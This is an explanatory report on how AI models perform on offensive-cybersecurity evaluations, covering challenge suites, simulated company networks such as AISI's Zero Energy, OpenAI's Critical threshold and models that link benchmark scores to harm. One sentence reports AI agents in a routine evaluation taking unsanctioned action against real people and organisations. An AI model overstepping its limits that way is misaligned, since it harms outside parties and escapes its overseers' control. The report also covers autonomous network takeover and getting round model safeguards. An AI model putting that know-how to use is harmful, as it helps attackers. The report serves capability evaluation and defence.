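Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular breaks the results down by predicted difficulty:

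| Band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty bands did not fully match the models' results. Both models solved Hard challenges more often than Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones. Chance may explain part of this, but the features Irregular uses to predict difficulty may also affect models less than people. The total is more reliable than the individual bands because it doesn't depend on the predictions. Irregular says both models faced the same snapshot but does not give the dates of the runs, which matter under its own rule.

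The models' failure on all seven Elite challenges doesn't rule out some ability at that level. A model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time, and some of the seven may have no solution.

The highest achievable score on FrontierCyber is unknown because some targets may have no usable flaw. Any such targets would lower the maximum, just as broken tasks do in other suites.

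### Discoveries that are not test scores

During these runs, Astra found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol did not. One let an attacker with network access run code on a widely used database server. Another gave control of a common browser's engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a complete attack would need a further flaw. A third let a phone app change or delete text messages that it had permission only to read.

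Other tests have also uncovered previously unknown flaws. While working on OpenAI's set of recent V8 flaws, Astra found and exploited two new ones. The runs for *SEC-bench Pro* found three new flaws, which earned $20,000 from Google's bounty programme. Models from 2025 found the 34 flaws reported from CyberGym, so such discoveries are now fairly common.

Finding a zero-day is strong evidence that a model can discover flaws, because the model cannot have read the answer, but it is nearly useless for ranking models. Irregular attributes this partly to the choice of target, the tools, the help a model received and luck. After the maker repairs a flaw, no later model can discover it under the same conditions. Counts of discoveries also rarely come with a record of failed searches, so readers usually can't tell whether three flaws took ten attempts or ten thousand.

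Flaws vary in importance. Some are in code that most installations never run or that an attacker's input never reaches. A model that reports 50 of these may be less dangerous than one that reports a single browser flaw and can exploit it.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for matching safeguards to capabilities, the highest level for cybersecurity is called Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them, in many well-defended critical systems and without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a complete, new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

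On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach it.

The most direct evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools. The experts supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas or steer it. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once and search the web.

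One target was a browser. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the sandbox, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours. The other target was the core of an operating system, where Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model combined several flaws in this second test, while its system card says the model found several and used one.

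These results are impressive but do not meet the first condition as written, because it requires many systems and OpenAI describes successes against two. The browser test also needed a person to notice the missing defences and set a new task, so the model did not work entirely without human help. Irregular, the outside evaluator, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be true, since Irregular tested without internet access and may have allowed much less time, but its tests do not confirm the most important part of OpenAI's case.

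OpenAI is also reporting on its own product. It chose the threshold, ran the browser and operating-system tests, and changed the grading of one public suite. The Critical label led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, which is a reason to take the claim seriously. But the label also advertises the model's strength, and the launch page presents the perfect ExploitBench score as a selling point. Irregular's evaluation is somewhat independent, but Irregular carried it out with OpenAI, and its challenges are private.

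OpenAI has withheld the product names and exploit details because many systems may still be unpatched. Once the vendors have published patches, other researchers could judge how serious the flaws were and how well defended the targets had been. Tests on single programs are not enough to assess the second Critical condition, which is carrying out a complete attack from a general goal. The nearest evidence for that comes from Irregular's multi-stage scenarios and from simulated networks.

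## Complete attacks on simulated networks

A single exploit rarely gets an attacker to their goal. Someone who breaks into a company's website may find that the customer records are on another machine, which accepts only staff logins. To test whether a model can complete a whole attack, evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines.

### What a network adds to a single challenge

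On a range, an agent typically starts with a foothold in the network and a single goal that takes many steps to reach, such as control of every machine. It begins with reconnaissance, finding out what machines exist and what each one does. If it gets into one of them, it may find a password there that also opens another, and it can move through the network by repeating this. Nearly every file in a capture-the-flag challenge is part of the puzzle, but much of what an agent finds on a range is useless, so it has to decide which of a dozen machines to work on for the next hour.

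Mistakes also have longer-lasting effects. An agent that records a password for the wrong machine, or forgets that one of its commands changed a setting, may not run into problems until hours later. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that perform well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or correct their own errors. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* adds that a complete operation can take an expert weeks or months.

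AISI used to adapt public capture-the-flag challenges for its tests. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute switched to building its own ranges because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and barely represented defenders' monitoring.

Ranges take more care to run than puzzles. RAND saw one model save time and money by using what another model had left behind when it attacked the same system earlier. Evaluators have to restore the whole network before every run, or a model will get credit for some of an earlier model's work.

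### Forty websites in one environment

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on something between a single challenge and a network. It runs 40 web challenges from NYU CTF Bench and five other sources side by side on one virtual machine. The agent gets no list of the sites, so it has to scan the machine, work out what is running, and decide which sites to work on and when to give up. Unlike the machines in a company network, the sites are unrelated, so breaking into one doesn't generally help with the next.

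The agent reports findings as it goes and labels each with one of five levels. From lowest to highest, these are identifying a service, listing its details, finding a flaw, exploiting it and demonstrating the damage. After the run, a grader compares the findings with the known solution and marks each stage as covered, partly covered or missed.

The six models found few flags:

| Model | Correct flags, out of 40 | Wrong flags |
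|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 2 |

(Rani and colleagues write that Opus 4.5 submitted no wrong flags, but their results list one.)

Opus 4.5 solved 17.5% of these challenges, compared with 59% of NYU CTF Bench and 82% of Anthropic's version of Cybench. The extra searching may not explain the drop, because the scaffold, the budget and the mix of challenges were different too. The scaffold also did much of the searching itself. It queued every service it found and sent a separate team of agents to each, so the model seldom had to choose between targets.

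Four of the six models reached all 40 sites but found at most 11 correct flags, so they must have struggled mainly after reaching a site. The study is therefore better evidence about how well models exploit web flaws on a fixed budget than about how well they choose targets. Giving the same agents the same 40 challenges one at a time would show how much the shared environment lowered their scores.

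### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, an AISI range, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, while an earlier account gives 14, so comparisons with human time on this range are rough.

Experts laid out the steps in sequence, so AISI can score a run by how many steps the agent completed. But the steps may not be equally hard, so an agent that completes 16 of 32 hasn't necessarily done half the work.

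AISI gave two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, up to 10 million tokens per run, and later models up to 100 million. The best model before April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview then averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 runs, the first complete attacks on the range.

The average of 22 steps across ten runs includes three complete runs of 32 steps each. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 had completed.

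The failed runs also suggest where the difficulty lies. Suppose that every step had the same chance of success, *p*, and that one failure ended the run. Three complete runs in ten would then imply:

*p*<sup>32</sup> = 0.3, so *p* ≈ 0.963

At that rate, failed runs would end after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's failed runs got about six steps further, which suggests that the hardest steps come later in the chain. The agents may instead have run out of tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the 100-million-token limit.

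The downloadable model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI points out that it's impossible to tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, although it had matched the newer Opus 4.6 on separate challenges. Downloadable models thus seemed further behind on the network than on separate challenges, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has so few simulated networks.

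Attempts on the range are cheap. AISI estimated the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for either Opus model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse than the other three models.

In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few runs, the improvement from three to six is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance. The newer version's result on a second range also suggests that it was stronger.

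### Cooling Tower and the missing defenders

The second range, Cooling Tower, involves operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs.

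AISI first reported on the two ranges in a post about seven models' attempts at them, which appeared in March 2026, judging by the order of posts on its blog. By May, one model had completed both. The ranges were not yet saturated, since even that model failed in 4 of 10 runs on one and 7 of 10 on the other. But AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

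The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defenders or defensive software, and the agent starts with access to the network. As in ordinary challenges, there is no penalty for setting off an alarm, so an agent that tries everything can do as well as a careful one.

Based on Mythos Preview's first results, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. Ghanem described defensive tools as part of AISI's range designs in February 2025, but the ranges AISI reported on in July 2026 still had none.

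### Irregular's scenarios

CyScenarioBench, a private collection from Irregular, includes some of the opposition that AISI's first two ranges lacked. Irregular studies a real incident to work out what decisions the attackers faced, then turns these into an attack tree, a diagram of possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. It then builds a new network to match the tree, so a model can't rely on accounts of the original incident in its training data.

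The networks contain monitoring tools that respond to the attacker's actions. Some scenarios also include simulated employees, whose suspicion varies with their job, or recordings of meetings that contain useful information. A full scenario offers several routes, including dead ends, and Irregular records whether a model chose a bad route, lost track of its situation or failed to recover from an error. Irregular acknowledges that its measurements of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse, and that no simulation fully reproduces a working company.

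GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. If Irregular ran each scenario equally often, Astra's success rate on those nine was about 66%. Astra could complete nearly all the scenarios but not reliably, so they could still measure an improvement.

Because the scenarios are private, readers can't tell whether Astra's failures came from the defences or from the length of the attack. Irregular's short tasks give some evidence that the defences may have been the cause, since evasion was the only area in those tasks where Astra was no better than its predecessor. With only ten scenarios, two or three unusually easy or hard ones could also shift the average considerably.

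### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview's success, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that two such models had solved it.

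Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes a network with three parts, for corporate work, management and research. The network's protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated defensive software on the machines. The agent has to recover a stored credential for the research network's main administrator account. AISI gave the models this goal but no hints.

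The largest difference from The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route to the goal. The NCSC helped review the design and found no complete route, according to a second-hand account in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. As in Irregular's FrontierCyber, the evaluators didn't know in advance whether anyone could succeed.

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
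|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the limit AISI had set for The Last Ones.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, by the same calculation used for a perfect score on a suite. Success rates alone don't distinguish the two Astra models, but the newer one was 2.8 times as fast and cost about 40% as much. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is less informative because a network without a planned route has no fixed list of steps to count. A zero therefore doesn't show whether the model nearly succeeded or made no progress.

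#### Where the models started

AISI meant the models to start outside the company's internal network and break into one of its external machines first. A mistake in the router's configuration let them reach protected internal services directly, though they still had no login details. AISI calls this position "assumed compromise", meaning that the attack starts as if someone had already got in (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

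The runs therefore show what the models could do once inside the network, which is also what The Last Ones tests, but not whether either model could have broken in from outside. The mistake is unlikely to explain the gap between the generations, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test models starting both outside and inside the network.

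#### How well the network was protected

Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login credentials held on a machine, was off, as were the other protections in its group. It did not work properly on virtual machines that ran inside other virtual machines. Having it on might have made it harder to steal credentials along the way, which matters because the goal of the test is a credential.

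The software also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so the network was at least two months behind. A company that installs updates within days would have fewer known flaws, though many companies are slower.

Zero Energy is also smaller and tidier than most real networks. It has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. These omissions could make it easier or harder to attack than a real network. Cloud services bring protections that the models were not tested against, while old systems and careless users often give an attacker an easier way in. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

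#### Who was watching

The automated defensive software could react to the models, but no human or AI responded to incidents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra's nearly two days. An alert security team would have had that long to notice something odd and disconnect a machine, and even the fastest run would have given it a few hours. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders act in time.

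AISI had also disabled the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with attacks. That is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but someone using the public version would first have to get round those safeguards. The tests ran without internet access, and AISI monitored them separately. The institute had already disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

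### New techniques and a failed forecast

AISI was struck by the models' approach as well as the result. The models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that none of its earlier ranges had produced this kind of behaviour.

The finding is more persuasive because, unlike The Last Ones, where an agent follows a chain that an expert designed to work, as in a capture-the-flag challenge, Zero Energy had no planted route, and the Astra models had to put together an attack that the designers had not planned. Models have done something similar on a real system, AISI's own research platform. For less than £150 in tokens, one of several models found a five-step chain that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI thought a routine review would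 probably have missed it.

The result also bears on the second condition of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which is a new kind of end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports AISI's view that the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's decision to class both as Critical. The result is better evidence on this condition than OpenAI's own tests on single programs, and it comes from a government institute. It does not fully meet the condition, because the models did not carry out the break-in, one group of protections was off and nobody actively defended the network.

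AISI's work with the security company SpecterOps complicates its independence. SpecterOps helped build both The Last Ones and Zero Energy, and its *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) says that it also works with OpenAI on adversarial testing and advanced skills training. This doesn't mean that OpenAI knew anything about Zero Energy, and nothing in GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggests that it did. But AISI could remove the doubt by explaining how it keeps its designs from the companies whose models it tests.

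AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026, but progress still exceeded them. GPT-6 Astra was released only five months after Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's staff had designed the new network with the earlier results in mind and still expected it to last into 2027. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that they had expected it to last "for a lot longer".

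### A floor for the models, not for attackers

AISI regards the Zero Energy results as a lower bound. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the agent might improve them, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Because every completed run already succeeded, such improvements would show up as faster and cheaper attacks on this network, or as success on a harder one.

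The results set a floor on what the models can do, but not on how often they would succeed against real companies. An attacker would also need a way past the safeguards, a way into the network and enough time before someone noticed. Haigh cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Both can be true because many companies have weaker protections than Zero Energy and no capable security team.

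Tests with an active defender would address the largest remaining gap, and RAND has called for them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) provides a starting point with two scenarios from military exercises. One copies a technology company's network, with about 20 machines in seven sections. Both networks already contain traces of an earlier break-in. The attacking agent took over both networks when nothing was defending them.

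Alias Robotics, the company behind the CAI agent, reports in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that its automated defender greatly reduced attackers' success, to between 0% and 55%, once it could close connections and change rules during the attack. The company sells this kind of defence. The width of the range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the network. A defender can also stop an attack by cutting off everyone, including staff, so the figures would be more informative with a count of how many legitimate services kept running.

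AISI said in April that it would add active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response to its ranges. Zero Energy's machines have automated protection, but nobody responds to its alarms yet.

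## How far challenge scores predict the ability to carry out real attacks

Judging from a test score whether a model could attack a real organisation requires assumptions about what the test left out, such as defenders who respond to alarms. A test's predictive validity is how well its scores forecast performance on the ability it is meant to represent. For capture-the-flag tests, this is operational hacking ability, the ability to carry an attack on a real, possibly defended, organisation through to its goal.

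### The argument from flags to attacks

To conclude from a high score that a model can carry out real attacks, one needs three premises:

- A model that captures flags has real hacking skills.
- A real attack consists of those skills, used one after another.
- Nothing else limits an attack.

Few evaluators would accept all three as they stand. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers tests of the model Beam on challenges from the security company Irregular, calls strong performance "necessary but not sufficient" evidence that a model would help real attackers. According to the report, the challenges are isolated and don't test whether a model can stay inside a network, find new flaws at scale or attack hardened targets.

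A weaker version of the argument still shapes decisions. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), AI companies usually measure a model's capabilities and add safeguards if the results pass a threshold. The companies know what the model can do in a test, but not how much harm it would cause or how much the safeguards reduce that harm.

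### Flags as evidence of skill

The best evidence that challenges measure real skills is that models with high scores have also found zero-days in real software.

A flag is weaker evidence of the ability to carry out real attacks when the agent got it by a shortcut. Milner and colleagues traced how agents obtained their flags and placed each attempt on a five-point scale based on the stages of a professional security test. Genuine solves reached a depth of 4.3, compared with 2.8 for shortcuts. The exploitation stage was part of 89% of genuine solves and 42% of shortcuts. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, since a solve counted as genuine only if it contained an attack. The researchers recommend judging a test suite by how thorough the agents' attacks are instead of by how many flags they find. On InterCode-CTF, for instance, agents often found the flag without getting far through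 the stages.

A challenge also reveals that a flaw exists, and sometimes what kind. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of critical published flaws when given their descriptions and 7% without them. The gap is probably smaller for newer models, which have found flaws without any hint.

Challenges do measure real skills, but an average score over a mixture of challenges is a poor guide to any one skill and can hide large differences between models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were nearly tied on AISI's expert-level challenges but far apart on ExploitBench. They were closer again on ExploitGym, where, by Siddik's count, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120.

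### Google DeepMind's attack stages

Even if every flag reflected real skill, an attack might consist mostly of other work. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tried to connect test results to whole attacks. They work at Google DeepMind and use a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven stages:

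1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies the target.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares the malicious program or message.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets it to the target.
4. Exploitation: the attacker uses a flaw to make the target do something its owner did not allow.
5. Installation: the attacker secures a lasting presence.
6. Command and control: the attacker sets up a way to direct the compromised machines.
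7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals, spies or destroys.

Rodriguez and colleagues are mainly concerned with cost. Finding an unknown flaw can take experts months, so only well-funded groups attempt some kinds of attack. If a model makes an expensive stage cheap, many more people can afford the attack, even if the model does nothing a human expert couldn't. They propose to track these costs as statisticians track inflation, using a "basket" of typical attacks instead of groceries. To fill it, they examined records of breaches and more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks, then chose seven types, from phishing to attacks that use zero-days.

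They then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the resources needed to repeat 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts assumed that a Google specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks where it was a bottleneck |
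|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

(The paper appears to describe these as averages over only the attacks where the stage was a bottleneck. But four of the shares are below 10%, and together they add up to about 100%, so they probably cover all 13 attacks.)

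These shares limit how much a model can save an attacker by being good at one thing. If stage *i* makes up a share *s*<sub>i</sub> of the cost, and a model removes a fraction *r*<sub>i</sub> of that stage's cost, then

total saving = Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> × *r*<sub>i</sub>

A model that made exploitation free and helped with nothing else would cut the attacker's total cost by about 10%. One that cut the cost of both weaponization and exploitation by 90% would reduce the total by about 41%.

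Attackers often build an exploit before they deliver it, so some of the skill that challenges measure belongs to weaponization, the most expensive stage. A single attack can also change an average greatly. The final stage costs $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without SolarWinds. And the experts estimated the cost of famous attacks, which probably cost far more to prepare than ordinary crimes.

Rodriguez and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, to measure what a model could contribute to an attack. With up to 30 commands per challenge, the model solved 11, including four of the eight easy ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and identification, 30% of those on developing malicious software, 11% of those on gathering information and 6% of those on exploiting flaws. The researchers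 concluded that models of the time could help attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but could not give them breakthrough abilities.

On Irregular's current challenges, GPT-6 Astra is far better at exploiting flaws than at evading detection, a reversal of the strongest and weakest areas on the earlier challenges. The two sets of challenges differ, so this is not a trend, but it shows that the weakest skill can differ between models.

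The framework is meant to produce a score for how much a model lowers the cost of attacks. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, Rodriguez and colleagues present a heatmap of potential savings by attack type and stage. They did not measure how many hours the model would save a real attacker, so estimating savings from success rates remains a matter of judgement.

An attacker also has to combine the stages of an attack. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differed from low-risk ones mainly in orchestration, meaning how they organised many tasks and tools into one operation, rather than in technical skill. The sample contains only people Anthropic caught, but if the finding is right, a test with one target and one flag measures little of what makes a user dangerous.

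### Thirty-two steps in a row

As an illustration, not a description of any real attack, suppose an attack has 32 steps, the same number as The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. If a model has the same chance *p* of completing each step, and its success at one step doesn't affect its chances at the others, it completes the whole attack with probability *p*<sup>32</sup>.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 |
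|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model that improves from 50% to 80% on single steps has clearly progressed, but it still almost never completes the attack. Its chance of completing the attack rises mostly after its success rate per step passes 95%. By then, a challenge suite on which it has similar success rates is nearly saturated.

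One version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and another finished it in 6 of 10. In the illustration, the completion rate rises from 30% to 60% when the success rate at each step improves by only 2.1 percentage points. On a suite of 40 challenges, two models that far apart would differ by less than one solved challenge on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an evaluator would need about 900 independent challenges for each model, more than four times as many as NYU CTF Bench contains.

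In a real attack, the steps are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance of completing it. Agents can retry failed steps. If a model succeeds on 80% of attempts and can try each step three times, its chance of passing a step is 1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 99.2%, and its chance of completing the attack rises from 0.08% to 77%.

Failing some steps also blocks everything after them. If a model always completes 31 of an attack's 32 steps but completes the other only 30% of the time, it finishes 30% of its attacks. Its average success rate per step is 97.8%, so an evaluator who knew only the average and assumed all the steps were equally hard would overestimate its completion rate at 49%.

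Difficulty can also vary between networks. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and a model has a 100% chance of completing each step on half of the networks and a 90% chance on the other half. Its average success rate per step is 95%. If that rate applied to every network, the model would finish 19% of its attacks, but it finishes 52% because its failures are concentrated on the harder networks.

A defender makes retries risky for an attacker. If the model with an 80% success rate from the earlier example can retry as often as it likes and nobody is watching, it always finishes eventually. If each failed try has a 5% chance of getting it caught and shut out, it finishes 67% of its attacks. If that chance is 25%, it finishes 14%. The model's skill is the same in all three cases, so scores from challenges without a defender could not distinguish them.

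### What else limits an attacker

Hacking ability is not the only thing that limits an attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that the danger also depends on whether attackers adopt a model and how much damage they could do with it. In their tests, models complied with most requests for help with hacking, but the models' answers were only moderately accurate. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate because the models gave attackers little practical advantage. The accuracy results are out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on them. An attacker still needs a model whose safeguards don't block the attack, a target worth attacking and a way to profit before someone intervenes.

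Some of these limits may be weakening. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. People who download a model can remove its safeguards. Other limits, such as the need to find a buyer for stolen data, depend less on the model.

### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

In March 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) pointed out that no cyber benchmark linked its scores to concrete threats, such as whether a model could carry out a ransomware attack by itself. Later that year, Murray and colleagues tried to supply such a link in a project led by SaferAI, a non-profit. They built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each, the expected harm per year is

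number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. With AI, 120 groups each make 15 attempts and 8% succeed. The damage per success stays the same, and the expected harm rises to $28.8 million. Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues use logarithms to divide the increase among them. The higher success rate accounts for 44% of the increase. The rest comes from more attackers and more attempts per group, which a hacking test does not measure.

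They estimate the chance of success step by step, using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK that sorts attackers' actions into 14 goals. If *B* is the model's benchmark score, the chance of completing the attack is

*P*(success) = Π *P*(step *i* succeeds, given that step *i* − 1 succeeded and given *B*)

This does not assume that the steps are independent, since each estimate takes the previous success into account. But failing any step counts as failing completely.

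The researchers represent a model's score by the hardest task it can solve, using either Cybench or BountyBench for each factor. They consider an AI that matches the best systems of autumn 2025, which solved about 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks, and one that saturates both benchmarks.

People with security expertise then judged what each level would mean for attackers. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of task difficulty. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence in that range. The experts discussed their answers online, then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts,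 and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the autumn 2025 level increased expected harm, and an AI that saturated the benchmarks increased it further. The largest increase at the autumn 2025 level was in phishing by amateurs, which has little in common with capture-the-flag challenges. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across all scenarios.

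The AI of 2025 seemed to reduce the harm in two scenarios, large-company ransomware and state espionage. Simulated experts argued that it would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the drop was an artefact, because they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages.

The human answers were uneven too. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, people predicted much larger increases in harm than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the figures for decisions and acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data links a benchmark score to a change in any of these factors. Their method therefore records experts' beliefs about the link between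 challenges and attacks but does not test them. It is still useful because two people who disagree about the total can find out which factor they disagree on.

Murray and colleagues chose their benchmarks partly because the scores still had room to rise, but Cybench reached its ceiling within months. Any factor that depends on Cybench now has the same value for Claude Opus 4.6 as for GPT-6 Astra, since both can be expected to solve the hardest task. The losses of 2026 are also hard to use to check the "saturated" estimates, because these assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to such an AI and that defenders do not adapt.

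### What failure shows and what success shows

Failure on easy challenges supports a stronger conclusion than success does. A model that lacks a skill an attack requires can't carry out that attack alone, whereas success shows only that the model has one of the things it needs.

An invented example shows how unequal the two kinds of evidence are. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can carry out a certain attack. An easy suite would be passed by 99% of models that can carry out the attack, but also by 80% of those that can't, because most recent models pass it.

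- If the model fails the suite, the probability drops from 20% to about 1%.
- If it passes, the probability rises to only 24%.

On a harder suite, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. If 60% of capable models and 5% of the others would pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is capable to 75%, while a failure lowers it only to about 10%. Evaluators who want strong evidence both for and against capability therefore need an easy suite as well as a hard one. Once every new model passes the easy suite, its results no longer help distinguish capable models from the others.

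Failing the challenges is evidence that a model cannot carry out real attacks, but only if the test brings out what the model can do. Cybench did not do this while GPT-5.6 Sol was refusing most requests. Failure is also evidence only about attacks that the model carries out alone. Rodriguez and colleagues list cases in which attackers used AI to research targets, write scripts and draft more persuasive messages, at a time when Gemini 2.0 Flash could solve only 11 of 50 challenges. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls success on challenges necessary for real attacks, which is therefore correct if the model must do all the hacking, but not if it only has to help a person.

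### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra across tests

Irregular gave two successive OpenAI models the same three sets of tests, so readers can compare changes in individual skills with changes on harder tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% | 6 |
| Single skills: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | 15 |
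| Single skills: evading detection | 51% | 52% | 1 |
| CyScenarioBench, multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% | 32 |
| FrontierCyber, real systems | 15% | 38% | 23 |

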